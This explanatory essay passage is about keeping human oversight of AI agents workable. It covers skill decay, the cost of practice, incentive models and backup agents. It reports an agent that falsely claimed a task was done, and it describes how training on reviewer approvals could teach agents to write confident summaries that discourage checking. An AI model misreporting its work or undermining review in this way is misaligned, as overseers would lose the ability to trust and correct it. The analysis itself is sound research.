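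In an International Air Transport Association survey of 5,650 pilots, summarised by the regional aviation safety group RASG-PA (2024), the overall view was that manual flying skills can be lost without regular use. This opinion is informed, but it does not show how much practice is enough.

### Rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers of AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers could also rotate people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which would relieve fatigue as well. If a reviewer misses an error the employer planted, the employer could give them a break, rotate them or retrain them.

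Some organisations already restrict AI use for similar reasons. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) describe rules that require people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI. They also cite the energy company Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI to work on it.

At the billing firm, two engineers could take turns handling a sample of refunds and payment faults. This would also keep the firm from depending on a single knowledgeable engineer, whose resignation would suddenly make oversight harder to resume. The right amount of practice is unknown. In Park and colleagues' speculative simulation, even people who did a fifth of all tasks unaided kept less than a third of full capability.

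### Comparing the premium with the loss

A firm can judge whether practice is worth paying for with a simple comparison. Practice pays if

yearly cost of practice < yearly chance of needing to return × extra loss if people are unprepared

The extra loss is the loss when an engineer returns without practice, minus the loss when an engineer returns with it. It excludes damage that even a well-prepared engineer could not have prevented.

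Suppose the billing firm makes these assumptions, all of them invented except the 76 days, which come from the earlier example of an engineer returning after a year:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Practice | 24 days a year |
| Cost of an engineer's day | $600 |
| Time to catch up without practice | 76 days |
| Time to catch up with practice | 10 days |
| Loss from faulty billing while she catches up | $2,000 a day |

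Practice costs 24 × $600 = $14,400 a year. Without it, the engineer needs 66 more days to catch up, each costing $2,600 in wages and faulty billing, so the extra loss is $171,600. Practice pays for itself if the chance of needing to return is above 8.4% a year (14,400 / 171,600). It prevents an average loss of $17,160 a year if that chance is 10%, but only $8,580 if it is 5%, which is less than the practice costs.

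Whether practice is worth its cost depends heavily on how well it works. If it only halved the time to catch up, from 76 days to 38, it would prevent a loss of $98,800, and the chance of return would have to exceed 14.6% to justify the cost. Less practice may then be better value. Four days a year would cost $2,400, and if even that halved the catch-up time, it would be worth the cost at any chance of return above 2.4%.

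A company that could not survive two months of faulty billing may also sensibly pay more than the average loss to guard against that risk, as people do when they insure a house. The formula also leaves out the chance that an engineer practicing on real cases will find faults in the agent's work before they grow.

### How a better agent changes the calculation

A more reliable agent lowers the chance that anyone has to return. But it may also raise the extra loss if someone does, because a firm that trusts the agent will delegate more to it, and a faster agent changes the system more. The expected loss is the chance of having to return multiplied by that extra loss, so it can rise or fall.

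Suppose a new agent makes so many changes that an unpractised engineer would need 150 days to catch up instead of 76, while a practised one still needs 10. The extra loss rises from $171,600 to $364,000. The expected loss falls from $17,160 to $14,560 a year if the chance of return drops from 10% to 4%, but rises to $21,840 if the chance drops only to 6%.

The cost of resuming oversight probably levels off eventually, while the chance of an agent's error could keep falling. If errors were the only reason to return, regular practice would at some point stop being worth the effort in most domains. But people may also have to return because a supplier withdraws its agent, a court orders an audit, or the two companies fall out over money, and better AI doesn't necessarily make those events rarer.

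### When a firm keeps workers engaged

Singh and colleagues build the fall in practice into a model of a firm with two periods to plan for. In each, the firm chooses how much of the work to route through a person who does it worse than the AI. Expected output is

(1 − π)[α + δh(s − α)] + πs

Here s is the person's unaided skill, α is the AI's capability when it works, and π is the probability that it fails. The person's engagement in the work is h, from 0 to 1, and δ measures how much her involvement affects the result. Because s is below α, more engagement lowers output today. It also changes her skill in the next period:

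next skill = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Her skill stays level when her engagement is h = γ/(φπ + γ), where φ is the speed of learning, γ is the speed of erosion and π is the AI's failure rate. The engagement she needs rises as the AI becomes more reliable, so the formula expresses Bainbridge's irony. With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values from one of the paper's examples, she needs an engagement of 0.63 if the AI fails 35% of the time and 0.98 if it fails 1% of the time.

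If workers cannot change employers, the firm engages them only to have someone available when the AI fails. It does not engage them in the last period, because there is no later period to prepare for. In the first period, it aims for a target level of skill and engages the least skilled workers most, because in the model they learn fastest and their pay rises least as they improve. If the firm expects fewer AI failures later, it lowers the target. A rise in the AI's later capability has no effect, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is not working.

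Worker mobility changes this incentive. If two firms pay the same market wage and workers prefer the job that builds more valuable skills, each firm has a reason to engage workers in order to attract them. This reason is strongest for workers just below the AI's level, so a firm may shift its effort from the least skilled workers to the most skilled.

But a worker can also take her new skill to the other firm. When workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, this risk leads firms to invest less than they would if workers couldn't move. Training people can also leave a firm worse off than its rival. In one numerical example, a firm that engages its workers fully earns 7.47 per worker, while a firm that does nothing and later benefits from the same pool of skilled people earns 7.73.

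The model shows why a firm may choose to let skills lapse, but it omits much of what makes return difficult. In the model, a worker knows immediately when the AI fails and can take over at her own skill level, so there are no hidden errors and she never has to catch up. Workers who are better than the AI never lose skill, contrary to the evidence on skill decay. The model also assumes that workers practise only when the AI fails, although a firm could switch the agent off in a copy of the system and have them practise as often as it liked.

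The risk of losing trained staff to competitors applies only to skills that are useful to any employer. Much of what the billing engineer learns concerns one firm's contracts and code, so a rival would have little reason to pay for it. The risk is therefore a weaker argument against practising on the firm's own system than against general training.

### Paying people to check an agent that rarely fails

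Even a firm that wants oversight may find it hard to pay for. When errors are rare, people must put effort into reviewing output that is almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them doing so rises sharply. This finding comes from *The human-AI contracting paradox*, a 2025 working paper by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, as described in a 2026 article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

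As an agent makes fewer mistakes, a firm may have to pay more to get someone to check its work. Suppose checking a day's invoices takes effort that an engineer values at $20. Her firm can't see whether she checks, only whether a wrong invoice went out, and it pays her a bonus on days when none did. If the agent makes a mistake one day in ten, she gets the bonus nine days in ten without checking. Checking earns her the bonus on only one extra day in ten, so the bonus must be at least $200 a day to make it worth her while. If the agent makes a mistake one day in a hundred, the bonus must be at least $2,000.

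Bastani and Cachon find that a firm may delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without human checks, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then check only where errors are likely. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which AI makes satisfactory work disproportionately easier. This raises the cost of motivating excellent work, and firms may replace good jobs with worse-paid, less demanding ones.

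The calculation changes if the firm can observe the checking in another way. It could plant an error one day in ten and pay $200 for each one the engineer finds. The average payment would then be $20 a day, however reliable the agent was. Someone would have to make planted errors that resemble real ones. Practice is easier still to pay for, because the firm can see whether she traced ten faults this month, but not whether she was paying attention on a day when nothing went wrong.

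### The case for letting the ability go

In many domains, humans will probably never need to return. If an agent that sorts a company's email starts doing it badly, the company can switch to another product the same afternoon without anyone having to understand the old one. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions by hand long ago, and most have never needed to go back.

People may also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will shrink as they learn to work with agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. On this view, today's difficulties are transitional, and designing permanent rules around them would be a mistake.

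Another AI system could take over from the agent instead of a person. A backup agent from a different supplier doesn't lose its skills without practice, and it could read the billing system's code and records much faster than a person, as the speed of the Bun port suggests. The firm might get more protection by spending its budget for human practice on a second agent and on testing the switch to it. The backup agent's advantage grows as AI improves, because people don't read any faster than before.

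Practice can also do harm where people are worse at the job than the AI. Singh and colleagues note that Waymo's driverless cars have lower crash rates than human benchmarks. Having people drive them regularly to stay in practice could cause deaths. When the road is ambiguous, a Waymo car sends a request for guidance to a remote specialist, who can help without driving.

In the billing example, suppose the main agent has a 10% chance of failing each year and a backup can take over in eight of ten such cases. The chance that a person must return falls to 2%, and practice costing $14,400 would prevent an average loss of only $3,432. Even if the backup failed half the time because it shared the main agent's weaknesses, practice would prevent an average loss of $8,580. On these assumptions, the firm should buy the backup and cut the monthly practice.

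### How well agents recover from errors

The case for AI replacements depends on an agent being able to take over work that has already gone wrong. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) tested this with six computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and sometimes typed commands. The researchers collected 619 runs in which the agents had failed and found the action that caused each failure. They then restored the computer to its state at that point, or at a point up to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue without telling it that anything was wrong.

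In one case, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that the job was done. The median error took 17 steps to become evident.

No agent recognised an inherited error in more than 44.0% of cases, even at the point in the run where it did best. The highest rate of complete recovery in at least one of three attempts was 25.5%. Recognising the error helped little, because agents often left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. They finished the task correctly in 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised the error and 12.2% of the runs in which they did not.

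These results are a reason not to rely on an agent to correct itself, but they understate what a second agent could do as a backup. The researchers tested agents on tasks they had already failed, which selects for their weaknesses. A firm that calls in a second agent would also tell it that something had gone wrong and could give it the bank's records. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best-known models in the study, are no longer the newest from their developers.

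Hu and colleagues also trained a small open model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, and its rate of recognising its own inherited errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. When the trained model took over Kimi-K3's failed runs immediately after the mistake, it completed 16.6% of them, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. A different model can therefore sometimes repair mistakes that the original cannot, but this advantage disappeared when the takeover came 15 or more steps after the mistake.

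### Replies to the case for letting go

Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents differ from search engines because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The difference is real, but their evidence that people are failing to adapt consists largely of self-reports and short studies, which cannot show how people will cope after several years.

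To the claim that alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will fail some of them, however well it works. This last point should still hold as AI improves. If sales wants generous refunds and finance wants strict ones, the firm must decide between them, though it can do so even if nobody is able to run the billing by hand.

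In their most useful reply, Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and that a tired reviewer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training on such approvals could teach an agent to produce confident summaries that discourage checking, and an AI overseer trained on the same approvals might learn to accept those summaries. They therefore want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

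These replies don't rule out a backup agent that has passed tests using planted faults and outside records. Where such tests are possible, the case for AI replacements is strong and will probably get stronger. The case is weaker where the backup resembles the main agent, where errors stay hidden for a long time, or where only someone who knows the domain can say what a correct result would be. In those cases, a firm that gives up human practice has few ways to discover that its replacement is wrong.

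### Which domains to keep within reach

Whether regular practice is worthwhile depends largely on the domain. Practice matters more when an unprepared return would do more harm. It matters less where mistakes can be undone, such as a wrong charge that a firm can refund, than where they are permanent, such as a fatal dose in a hospital. It also matters less when a second agent, an outside specialist or a simple manual procedure could take over, because the firm's own people are then less likely to have to return.

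If the billing firm knew three or four months ahead that its agent would be withdrawn, the engineer could study the system while the agent still ran it. The firm would avoid the $2,000 a day in faulty billing, and its only cost would be her extra wages of $39,600. Practice would then save money only if the chance of having to resume the work exceeded 36% a year.

| Domain | Severity | Reversibility | Substitutes | Warning | Sensible preparation |
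|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting office email | Low | High | Many | Rarely needed | None |
| Billing at a small firm | Moderate | Mostly high | A tested backup agent | Varies | Good records and a yearly drill |
| Payroll at a large employer | High | Partial | Few that can start at once | Days | Regular practice by several people |
| Dispatching ambulances | Very high | None | Few | Seconds or minutes | Frequent unaided work, mostly in simulation |

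These ratings are judgements and may not fit a particular organisation. A small firm whose contracts exist only in its bookkeeper's memory has fewer substitutes than the table shows, while an ambulance service has more if a neighbouring control room can take its calls and does not depend on the same agent.
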